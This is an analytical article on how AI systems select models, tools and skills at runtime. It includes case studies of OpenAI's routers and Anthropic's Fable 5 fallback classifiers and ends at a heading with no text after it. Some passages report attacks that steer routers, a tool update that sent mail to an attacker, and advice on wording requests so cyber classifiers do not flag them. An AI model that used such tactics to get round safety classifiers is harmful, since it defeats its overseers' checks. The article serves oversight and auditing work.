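# Who checks the selection step when an AI system assembles itself at runtime

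## What the selection step is, and why testing the parts does not cover it

An AI system that assembles itself at runtime uses software to choose some of its own components for each request. Customers may see a single assistant, but the system can draw on a dozen language models of different price and ability, several hundred tools (functions a model can call, such as a database search or a payment), and a library of skills (packages of instructions, often with scripts, for particular kinds of work). The selection step often has not been tested, even when the models, tools and skills have each passed a test.

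### One request, three kinds of selection

Suppose an insurance company employee asks such an assistant to read a storm-damage claim, check the policy and draft a letter to the customer. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building such assistants, offers model routing, tool search and skills together (Microsoft, 2026).

The request first goes to a model router, which picks the language model. Foundry's router is itself a trained model. According to Microsoft, it reads the whole request, including the assistant's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, estimates which model in its pool would do best, and forwards the request to that model. Microsoft says the choice also depends on the mode the customer sets. The default mode picks the cheapest model whose expected quality is within, say, 1% to 2% of the best one's, a cost-saving mode widens that margin to perhaps 5% or 6%, and a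 quality mode ignores price.

The chosen model now has to find the policy. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes one way to handle large collections of tools. At first the model sees only a search function and a few tools it often needs. It writes a query, the search returns the three to five closest matches, and the model calls one of them. The model can't choose a tool that the search fails to return. Anthropic added the search step because Claude gets markedly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

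Claude then writes the letter. It reads the name and short description of every installed skill at startup, and loads a skill's full instructions only when a task matches its description, according to Anthropic's *Skills overview*. If the company's letter-writing skill has a vague description, Claude may write the letter without using that skill.

A *selector* is the component that decides at runtime which model, tool or skill handles a request, and its *candidate pool* is the set it may choose from. Many model routers choose between two models by scoring each request for difficulty and sending those that score above a *threshold* to the stronger, more expensive one. Operators tune the threshold on a sample of typical traffic to get the balance of cost and quality they want. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term *control plane* from networking for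 the part of a system that decides which models run, as opposed to the models that do the work. The term fits tools and skills equally well. Mixture-of-experts models also route, and *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) treats their routing as the same decision problem on a smaller scale. But they route each token inside one network, so testing the network also tests its routing.

A *selection record* is a log entry showing what the selector chose, the candidates it chose from, the version of the selector, and the grounds for the choice. Microsoft's router gives the first of these by returning the name of the chosen model with each response. Anthropic's tool search gives more of the record, since its response contains the query, the shortlist and the tool that the model called. Such records are far from standard. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) found that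 current frameworks for monitoring AI systems omit routing data, and that the frameworks that document where AI components come from omit routers.

### How the selector enters the failure rate

Sort the requests into types $t$, and let $c$ range over the components that could handle them. The failure rate of the whole system is then

$$F = \sum_t \sum_c p(t)\, s(c \mid t)\, f(c,t)$$

where $p(t)$ is the share of requests that are of type $t$, $s(c \mid t)$ is the chance that the selector gives such a request to component $c$, and $f(c,t)$ is the rate at which $c$ fails on that type. Tests of components estimate $f$. They give no information about $s$.

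In this example with invented numbers, 10% of requests are hard. A strong model and a weak model each fail on 1% of easy requests. On hard requests, the strong model fails 2% of the time and the weak model fails 30% of the time.

| Hard requests sent to the weak model | Failures from easy requests | Failures from hard requests | System failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect routing) | 90% × 1% = 0.9% | 10% × 2% = 0.2% | 1.1% |
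| Half | 0.9% | 10% × 16% = 1.6% | 2.5% |
| All | 0.9% | 10% × 30% = 3.0% | 3.9% |

Neither model changes between the first row and the last. Tests of each model on the full mix of traffic would correctly give failure rates of 1.1% for the strong one and 3.9% for the weak one, but the system's failure rate could still be anywhere in between. Traffic statistics do not show the system's failure rate either. A router that sends a tenth of all requests to the strong model may be sending it the hard tenth, or only easy requests. The operator's dashboard shows the same 90/10 split in both cases, but the failure rate is 1.1% in the first and 3.9% in the second.

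Models in real pools differ enough for selection to matter. *LLM Router* (2026) reports results for a pool of frontier models on about 9,700 benchmark questions. On 61.5% of them, some models were right and others wrong, so the choice of model decided the outcome. Models probably disagree less on everyday requests, because benchmarks favour questions that separate one model from another. Routers achieve only a small part of the possible gain. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on a pool of twenty small models. According to figures collected in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model averaged 68.0% accuracy and the best router about 72%, while a perfect selector would have reached 91.6%. On the 410 questions that at most three of the twenty models could answer, two of the leading routers scored below 25%. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) covers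 21 routing methods and finds that most perform near a similar ceiling, plausibly because a router has to guess which model will succeed before any model has tried.

The same thing happens with skills. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers added irrelevant skills to a library and left the skills that a task needed unchanged. As the library grew, agents failed to load the skills they needed, so $s$ changed even though $f$ did not.

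### What audits of components miss

Neumann and Singh (2026) make the general case against testing parts separately in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They sort existing audits of language-model systems into two groups. Some examine the model, or one component such as a safety filter, while holding the rest constant. Others examine a finished application from outside, by its outputs. They argue that neither group covers the "cascade", the effects that build up as one component's output becomes another's input or determines which component acts next.

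Their worked example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside classification service labels the combined text a crisis, which switches the conversation to a different path, with an intervention plan, a therapeutic reply and a formal report. The database may have retrieved the right messages, and the language model may have written a reply that fit the plan it received. A passing complaint still became a workplace case, because one component's output determined which components ran next. Neumann and Singh expect agents to make this worse, because an agent that finds and picks its own tools builds the chain of components "on-the-fly", so nobody can audit it in advance.

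The number of possible configurations also makes it hard to test them all. *PLAIground* (Gravara, Marcelino and colleagues, 2026) points out that a workflow with $n$ steps and $m$ candidates for each has $m^n$ possible configurations. Five steps with ten candidates each make 100,000.

A combination can fail even when every part works, which is a stronger claim than the one in the illustration, where a selector only sent requests to the wrong model. The smallest formal case, in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), has three capabilities, the third of which requires the other two together. Two agents that each hold one of the first two can reach the third jointly but not alone. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) applies similar reasoning to skill libraries and looks for pairs of skills that are harmless singly but whose combined capabilities match a forbidden pattern. An obvious pair would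 be a skill that reads private files and another that sends data to a website. Such a pair can cause harm only if the agent loads both skills and acts on them, and the selector controls which skills are loaded.

The formula can account for this if $c$ stands for a whole combination of model, tool and skill. But $f$ then has a separate value for each combination, and testing the parts individually gives none of those values.

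### When testing the whole system is enough

A good reply to this argument is that testers can score the whole system's outputs, which already reflect the selector's mistakes. Such an end-to-end test measures $F$ directly, and the tester need not know $s$ or $f$. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) supports both sides. It constructs pairs of agents that are safe alone but unsafe together, and it also observes that a system of agents is itself a bigger agent. Vendors provide tools for end-to-end tests. Microsoft (2026), for example, offers a test kit that lets customers compare the router's picks, on their own prompts, with the single model they would otherwise have used.

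In practice, the candidate pool changes, real requests differ from the test requests, and some people try to steer the selector. The reply would hold if none of these things happened.

The pool of models behind a router can change after a customer has tested it. Microsoft's documentation described the set of models behind each router version as fixed, but in the summer of 2026 the company added three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 4.8 to the pool of an existing version and removed five retired models. Customers on default settings received the new pool without redeploying anything (only the Claude model needs a separate deployment), and InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) pointed out that no new version number alerted them. Customers who had drawn up their own list of permitted models did not receive the additions but were still subject to the removals. Microsoft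 sensibly advised customers to rerun a fixed set of representative requests after such a change, which implies that the earlier test result no longer holds once the pool changes.

Unrepresentative test requests can hide a bad selector. The worst router in the illustration sends every hard request to the weak model, but its measured failure rate drops from 3.9% to about 1.6% if only 2% of the test requests are hard, instead of 10%. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found a real case among safety routers, which try to send each request to the model least likely to answer it harmfully. They compared a router with the single model that, in hindsight, was safest. The router won at every pool size when test requests came from the same categories of harm as the training requests, but it never won when whole categories were new, and handling unfamiliar requests is the purpose of a safety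 router. It roughly tied with a single model chosen in advance, which is the only kind an operator can deploy.

*RerouteGuard* (2026) reports that three kinds of attack meant to steer a router's choice succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against four widely used routers. A router's average performance on ordinary requests predicts little about how it handles requests written to steer its choice.

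Even where all three conditions hold, an end-to-end test gives a failure rate but not its cause. The 2.5% in the illustration could come from a router that sends half the hard requests to the weak model, or from perfect routing to a strong model that fails on 16% of hard requests. The score doesn't show whether the system needs a better router or a better model. Neumann and Singh make a similar point in reply to advocates of whole-application testing, arguing that such tests may register that something went wrong but often cannot trace it to the interaction that caused it. *SkillSeam* (2026), a method for auditing skill collections, logs which skills an agent selected and read in each session because a single accuracy score cannot distinguish one kind of routing failure from another.

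### Four questions about any selection

The easiest of the four questions is whether the choice was eligible, meaning that the responsible people had approved the chosen component for this kind of request. Answering it requires the component's name and the list of approved components at the time of the choice. Microsoft recommends that customers use their lists of permitted models as a "compliance gate", and its router stays within the list even when it has to replace an unavailable model.

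Checking that a model was eligible does not establish that it was a good choice. Both models in the illustration are always eligible, and the failure rate still more than triples. Judging a choice requires knowing how the other candidates would have handled the same request, which an ordinary log does not record. *LLMRouter* (2026) gives this as a reason why routers are harder to evaluate than models, since the evaluator needs the performance of every candidate on every query and has to weigh it against cost. In a running system, somebody has to rerun a sample of past requests on the alternatives.

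A name in a log doesn't prove that the chosen component was the one that ran, because the log entry is only a statement about what happened and a component can keep its name while its contents change. Lotfi and colleagues describe postmark-mcp, an email tool for agents that behaved correctly for fifteen releases, until one added line copied every outgoing message to an attacker. An agent that selected the tool by name after that change made an eligible and reasonable choice but got different code from what it expected.

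*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) ranks auditors by how much of a system they can see. A company's own teams can look inside it, independent auditors under contract see part of it, regulators see part or all, and outside researchers and users can only send requests and read the answers. With Foundry's router, Microsoft keeps control of the routing decision, while the customer controls the mode, the list of permitted models and the logging. The insurer can therefore check eligibility from its own logs and estimate quality by sending old requests to other models, but it relies largely on Microsoft to report which model actually ran.

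## ChatGPT's routers for speed, distress and cyber risk

Since August 2025, OpenAI has introduced three routers that choose which model handles a request. One sent harder questions in ChatGPT to a slower reasoning model. Another sent emotional messages to a model meant to handle them with more care. A third, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, sent suspected hacking requests to a less capable model. Users often could not tell which model had answered them.

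### The GPT-5 router and its first day

GPT-5 was several models under one name. In its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI described a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them in real time. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. OpenAI said at launch that developers using its API, the interface for other software, would instead pick one of three sizes by name.

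OpenAI kept training the router on live traffic, using three signals: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Correctness matters most on hard questions, but somebody has to measure it. Training on preferences can reward pleasant but wrong answers. A switch is informative only if the user notices a problem and has another model to switch to, and OpenAI had removed the popular older model GPT-4o from the menu at launch.

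The router failed for a good part of its first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that "the autoswitcher broke" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Hard questions presumably went to the fast model. If so, users got worse answers although neither model had changed.

Altman's post, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, went further than the outage. OpenAI was also adjusting the router's "decision boundary", its threshold, so that users would get the right model more often, and it would make clearer which model was answering. So Altman was describing three separate faults:

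- **Availability:** the selector stops working.
- **Judgement:** the selector works but picks the wrong model.
- **Disclosure:** the people affected can't tell what it picked.

A backup router would fix only the first of these faults, and a label on each answer would fix only the last. But poor disclosure also hides the others. Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Those users had no reason to suspect a broken router when the answers were bad.

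OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to the news site The Decoder. GPT-4o returned to the menu for paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*. Users could then roughly test the router by sending the same question under both Fast and Thinking and comparing the answers. ChatGPT still switched users to a smaller model automatically after 3,000 Thinking messages in a week.

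Use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to figures from Altman reported by The Decoder. The rise is evidence against some users' suspicion that OpenAI was using the router to push costly requests onto cheap models, but the figures don't measure whether the router picked the right questions. In December 2025 OpenAI switched the router off for free users and for the low-cost Go plan, saying these users preferred the standard chat. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a cost cut. Both explanations may be true, since reasoning costs more and keeps users waiting.

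Eligibility, the easiest of the four questions, mattered little here because every candidate was an OpenAI model and users had no list of permitted ones. Only OpenAI could measure across many requests whether the choices were good. Users relied on ChatGPT's display to learn which model had run, and that information was still incomplete in mid-2026. According to OpenAI's help page, when the fast option, by then called Instant, passed a request to the reasoning model, ChatGPT did not always show a thinking trace if the reasoning was brief.

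OpenAI told administrators on the Enterprise plan that they could also redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model that used no credits. An employee who left the menu on Auto would then get the smaller model for those requests, and only the employer could change that setting.

### Moving sensitive messages to another model

In September 2025, after criticism of how ChatGPT had handled mental health emergencies, OpenAI announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that these models answered more slowly, thoughtfully, safely and consistently, and better resisted manipulative prompts.

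By the end of the month, users had noticed that ChatGPT was switching models on them. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by the OpenAI critic lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September, when technical data from the service showed prompts going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

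Users objected to being switched to another model without being told. The switch could happen mid-conversation without the user noticing, according to heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*. OpenAI had announced routing for acute distress, but Turley's "sensitive and emotional topics" covered far more, The Decoder observed. Some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that getting the system right would take time and gave itself 120 days to improve it.

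Turley compared the new router to the existing one, which already moved difficult questions to a reasoning model. The mechanism is similar, but users who select GPT-4o have chosen a model themselves, unlike those who leave the choice to ChatGPT by staying on Auto. Many GPT-4o users had campaigned only weeks earlier to get the model back.

Naming the model on request is also weak disclosure, because the user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. And because the router works message by message, the question "which model are you?" may go to a different model from the one that wrote the puzzling answer. Unless OpenAI built the feature to look back, the reply could name the current model instead of the one that wrote that answer. A small label on each answer would avoid both problems. OpenAI may have worried that a label would upset a distressed person, but the label could give a neutral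 model name without mentioning distress.

Outsiders could check very little else. They couldn't check which models were eligible, because OpenAI had not published the list, and users learned of one candidate by inspecting data. To judge the router's choices, they would have needed both models' answers to the same sensitive messages, preferably with clinicians to compare them. They probably wouldn't have noticed an outage, since far fewer messages trigger this router than the one that failed in August.

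In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic routing for free and Go users, including the routing of distressed users. It justified this by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. In terms of the failure-rate formula, OpenAI was arguing that $f$, the default model's failure rate on messages from distressed users, had fallen far enough that $s$, the routing, was no longer needed. That is a good reason to remove a selector if the benchmarks resemble real conversations with people in distress.

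Paying users kept some form of safety switching for longer. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it was ending automatic switching to reasoning for the Plus and Pro plans, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". The October version of *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated this. By December OpenAI had removed that page's whole paragraph on automatic switching, so its removal is weak evidence that safety switching has ended.

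### Rerouting suspected cyber requests in Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but restricted it as a precaution.

The developer Vaughan (2026) describes the restrictions in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, based on OpenAI's documentation. The model itself refuses clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. Automated classifiers monitor the rest of the conversation, and when they detect suspicious cyber activity, Codex sends the whole request to the less capable GPT-5.2. This is a *fallback*, a handover to another model because a classifier flagged the request or the first model was unavailable. After repeated flags,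 OpenAI can reroute every request from the account, including harmless ones. The reason for rerouting a request is then in the account's history, and nobody can determine it from the request alone.

OpenAI began rerouting requests before it had built a notice to tell users. On 12 February a paying user found that Codex had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and saw "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a response. The user posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026). OpenAI was then still planning to add notifications to its Codex products, according to a company statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. By April, Vaughan described both an in-product notice and the model field. The notice fixed much of the disclosure problem, and the field was better evidence than anything ChatGPT's users had, because a company could store it and search it later.

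Codex could route requests to ineligible models. A company that had approved only GPT-5.3-Codex could find that GPT-5.2 had written some of its code. Vaughan warns teams with compliance duties that their sessions may run on a different model from the one they configured. Customers of Microsoft's Foundry router can prevent this by listing the models they permit.

The classifier also flagged many people doing ordinary work. OpenAI had warned that developers doing security work might be affected while it calibrated the system, but people doing other kinds of work complained too. Vaughan cites dozens of reports, including one from a user tidying up a user interface and another from a contestant in a machine-learning competition. An error rate can't be calculated from these reports because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many sessions the classifier examined.

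Even a very accurate classifier would produce such complaints, because attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million coding sessions are malicious, and that the classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag about 5,000 innocent sessions, which is more than 98% of all the sessions it flags. A lower error rate would reduce the number of false flags, but OpenAI would still have to decide how many innocent users it was willing to inconvenience for each attacker it stopped.

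The best argument for rerouting is that a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, whereas a refusal would have stopped the work. But the weaker model's answer can cause harm if the user believes the stronger model wrote it. Anthropic has also used this kind of fallback, with Claude Fable 5.

Vaughan advises developers to ask Codex to review a login module for weaknesses to fix before release, rather than ask it to find vulnerabilities in the module. Vaughan offers no test of this advice. If it works, attackers can use the same wording, and the classifier's decisions would depend partly on how well people describe themselves. Researchers have since tested more directly how much wording can influence a router.

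Wrongly flagged users could report the error with a feedback command or apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verified their identity and then relaxed the restrictions. This was an odd form of appeal because it established who the user was without settling whether the flagged request had been harmless. Someone working on a web page had to prove their identity as if they were a security professional. The user who had posted the log reported being rerouted again even after verification.

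### How OpenAI's products choose models in late 2026

OpenAI has largely stopped routing by difficulty in ChatGPT. On most plans, users now choose a model and a thinking level from a menu, although OpenAI had predicted in the system card that a single model would take over the router's work.

| Product | Who picks the model | What can still change automatically |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | OpenAI sets the default, and users can select Think for harder questions | OpenAI ended routing by difficulty in December 2025 |
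| ChatGPT Plus and Pro | The user | Another model may take over at a usage limit; safety switching continued until at least October 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business | The user | The same change at usage limits; ChatGPT may also add reasoning to Instant |
| Codex | The user | Safety checks may delay, block or reroute a request |
| API | The developer | Safety checks may return an error |

OpenAI warns that automatic reasoning in the Business plan can use up a customer's reasoning allowance even while the menu shows Instant. A setting controls automatic reasoning.

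A user's menu choice does not always determine which model runs. When GPT-6 arrived in October, OpenAI automatically moved users who had selected "Latest" to the new model, while those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed with it. In newer versions of the menu, "Latest" means GPT-6.2. For free users, OpenAI's release notes for 7 October list GPT-6 Luna, but its help page in December lists GPT-5.6 Luna. A slow rollout may explain the difference, but a free user can't resolve it from these documents.

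The API has always followed a different rule from Codex for cyber requests. Under OpenAI's terms of February 2026, quoted in the same forum thread, the API would return an explicit error with the code cyber_policy when suspicious activity passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* applies the same rule to the current specialised models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation, or only one of its users if the organisation labels each user's requests with an identifier. Customers who want access back before a seven-day period ends can contact support.

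An error interrupts the work, sometimes halfway through a response, but software can detect it and the developer can decide what to do next, including whether to use another model. For an automated system, an error is usually safer than a switch to another model that looks like a normal response.

Codex moved in the same direction in June 2026, when OpenAI added a check for some GPT-5.6 models that delayed the response before releasing or withholding it. While waiting, the user could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which was faster but less capable, and OpenAI promised that Codex would "not silently switch models through this control". After a run of suspicious requests, the checks could apply to everything the account sent to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models. By July the checks also covered ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT*.

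The promise covered only that control, and other rerouting has continued. In November 2026 OpenAI still told customers that they might see a message saying a request had gone to a fallback model "to reduce cyber-abuse risk". Users now get a notice, at least in the cases OpenAI describes.

Regaining full access has become more demanding. Trusted Access is now part of a programme called Daybreak, and individual applicants need a paid plan and a physical security key as well as proof of identity. In August, according to OpenAI's help page, the verification process did not "support retries or appeals". By November some applicants could try again, but support staff still could not overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in the process, after which it removed the affected users' access and told them to reapply.

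Users who receive a formal warning for cyber abuse can appeal through a form. In August 2026, a warned user who had been writing ordinary web pages complained in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* that an automated reviewer had answered only "No".

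## Claude Fable 5 and the classifier that changes which model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking and biology. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, but added classifiers that screen each request and can send it to a weaker model, much as OpenAI's Codex does with suspected hacking.

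### Flagged requests at launch

The launch announcement named three subjects that triggered a fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). When a classifier detected one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Claude's apps told the user. To release the model sooner, Anthropic set the classifiers to flag too much rather than too little, and most biology questions triggered the fallback. Even so, more than 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no fallback.

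For developers using the API, the default was instead to block a flagged request and return the category of the refusal, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The developer could then retry on another model or have Anthropic's servers do so automatically. A company that had approved only Fable 5 could leave fallbacks off and never receive an answer from Opus 4.8. Codex did not offer that choice.

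### The hidden safeguard

The 319-page system card also described a safeguard that the launch announcement left out. It covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026) reproduced the original passage, which Anthropic replaced two days after launch. Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model" for these requests, and users would not be told. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable's answers less useful. It might alter the prompt, add steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or apply a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

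Three news reports described the hidden safeguard incorrectly. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that it targeted distillation. Fortune (2026) described a switch to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests. The original passage lists distillation among the safeguards that users could see and rules out a switch to another model. The revised system card is consistent with this, describing the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

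So the classifier was choosing between two versions of Fable 5. A log entry naming Fable 5 would have been correct either way, and a reader couldn't have told whether the user received the weakened version.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that a technical barrier would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

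The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who objected to both the restriction and its concealment. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same kind of research it was hindering elsewhere.

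Anthropic changed the policy the day after launch and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Requests flagged for frontier model development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. This addressed the complaint about concealment but left the restriction in place. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

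### The argument for hiding it

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic apologised for its choice but described a real trade-off. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a notice tells attackers whether each attempt was caught, so they can keep rewording a request until it passes. The classifier therefore has to flag a wide range of similar requests, including some from innocent users. Mowshowitz still thought hiding the safeguard was worse. If it affects 0.03% of requests but a much larger share of users start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd, the suspicion does more damage than the extra false positives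 would. Mowshowitz thought visibly switching models in ten times as many cases would have been less disruptive.

Researchers also objected that hidden changes could distort evaluations, according to WinBuzzer. Suppose a laboratory tests how well Fable 5 designs training infrastructure. Every question is about a restricted subject, so the low overall rate of 0.03% doesn't apply. A poor score could mean that the model is bad at the task or that the safeguard weakened it. Testers can set aside the affected questions or score them separately if the fallbacks are visible, but they can't even count them if the safeguard is hidden. Groups that measure these skills to warn of danger would have had the same problem, unless Anthropic gave them special access.

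Mowshowitz pointed out in Anthropic's defence that every AI company already weakens some answers through training, in ways users can't see. But a weakness from training is in the model everybody uses, so tests can find it. A runtime safeguard depends on how a classifier labels each request, so it might weaken answers in a test but not in similar real work, or the reverse.

Later evidence suggests the trade-off was milder than Anthropic feared, at least for frontier model development. By September 2026, when the classifier had been visible for three months, this category had one of the lowest false-positive rates, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic has not published the rates, so outsiders can't tell how much narrower a hidden version would have been.

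Anthropic has also made probing more expensive. It now charges for refusals in these categories even when Claude has written nothing, so somebody who tries a thousand wordings pays for every one. Users also pay when a harmless request is refused by mistake, which is presumably why the charge applies only where such mistakes are rare.

### What the benchmarks measured

Independent testers could include Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score, which measured the product customers received, or count every refusal as a failure, which measured what Fable 5 would do alone. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. The table combines them with an Anthropic figure for Terminal-Bench.

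| Test | Tasks that Fable 5's classifiers blocked or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled form) | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | At least 38% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | About 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding in a terminal) | 20.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult expert questions) | 9% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests combined) | About 8% |

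Anthropic did not report a separate ProgramBench result for Fable 5 because its cyber classifiers block the benchmark's core task, working out what a compiled program does. This is ordinary engineering work, but attackers do it too. Opus 4.8 answers when the classifiers block Fable 5, so a score that included these fallbacks would have measured Opus 4.8 but been reported as Fable 5's.

The figure for GPQA Diamond comes from two scores published by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as its fallback, the second-best result on the test. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. Yet the same change in scoring lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four benchmarks that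 the fallbacks mainly affected.

Terminal-Bench shows the effect of a fallback more directly, because Anthropic also tested Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the trials it finished itself, the whole 3.7-point loss came from the fifth of trials that Opus 4.8 took over, and the score on those trials dropped by about 18 points.

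On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks that fell back to another model. The flagged tasks may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap. The testers had some trouble separating the two groups because the switch could happen mid-task. They had to search the logs for it, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer.

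### What an average fallback rate hides

The figure of more than 95% of sessions without a fallback is compatible with large differences between users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of users are biologists or security specialists whose sessions always fall back, and that everyone else has a fallback in 1% of sessions. The average fallback rate would be just under 5%. Most users would hardly notice the classifiers, but the specialists would in effect be using Opus 4.8. In the failure-rate formula, $s(c \mid t)$ would be close to 1 for Opus 4.8 on their type of request.

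The hidden safeguard's average of 0.03% of traffic was equally uninformative about the organisations it affected. If the affected traffic all came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would have weakened 3%.

Long tasks are also more likely than short ones to trigger a false flag. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of one, a chat of ten requests has about a 1% chance of at least one, and a coding job of 500 requests has a 39% chance. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench runs, Opus 4.8 handled the rest of the task after a fallback, so an early flag could leave it doing most of the work. Anthropic had advertised that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task, so users risk losing Fable 5 on the tasks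 where they most want it.

The average also moves whenever Anthropic changes a classifier. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June and restored it on 1 July with a new cyber classifier. The company Anthropic warned that this one would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compared the two releases on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the score had dropped by about 10 points to 54.8%. The loss was very uneven:

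| Kind of work | June release | July release |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from the records of a running system | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional-services tasks for agents (a separate benchmark) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor attributed the drop to the new classifier. This fits Anthropic's earlier warning about debugging, though a count of the fallbacks in each category would have settled the question. As with Foundry's changing pool of models, a customer's debugging test results from June were no longer valid in July.

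In August, by contrast, a retrained biology classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic deliberately had the first version block almost all biology questions, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The new version let through everyday questions about symptoms and lab results but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so drug designers gained very little.

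### Where flagged requests go now

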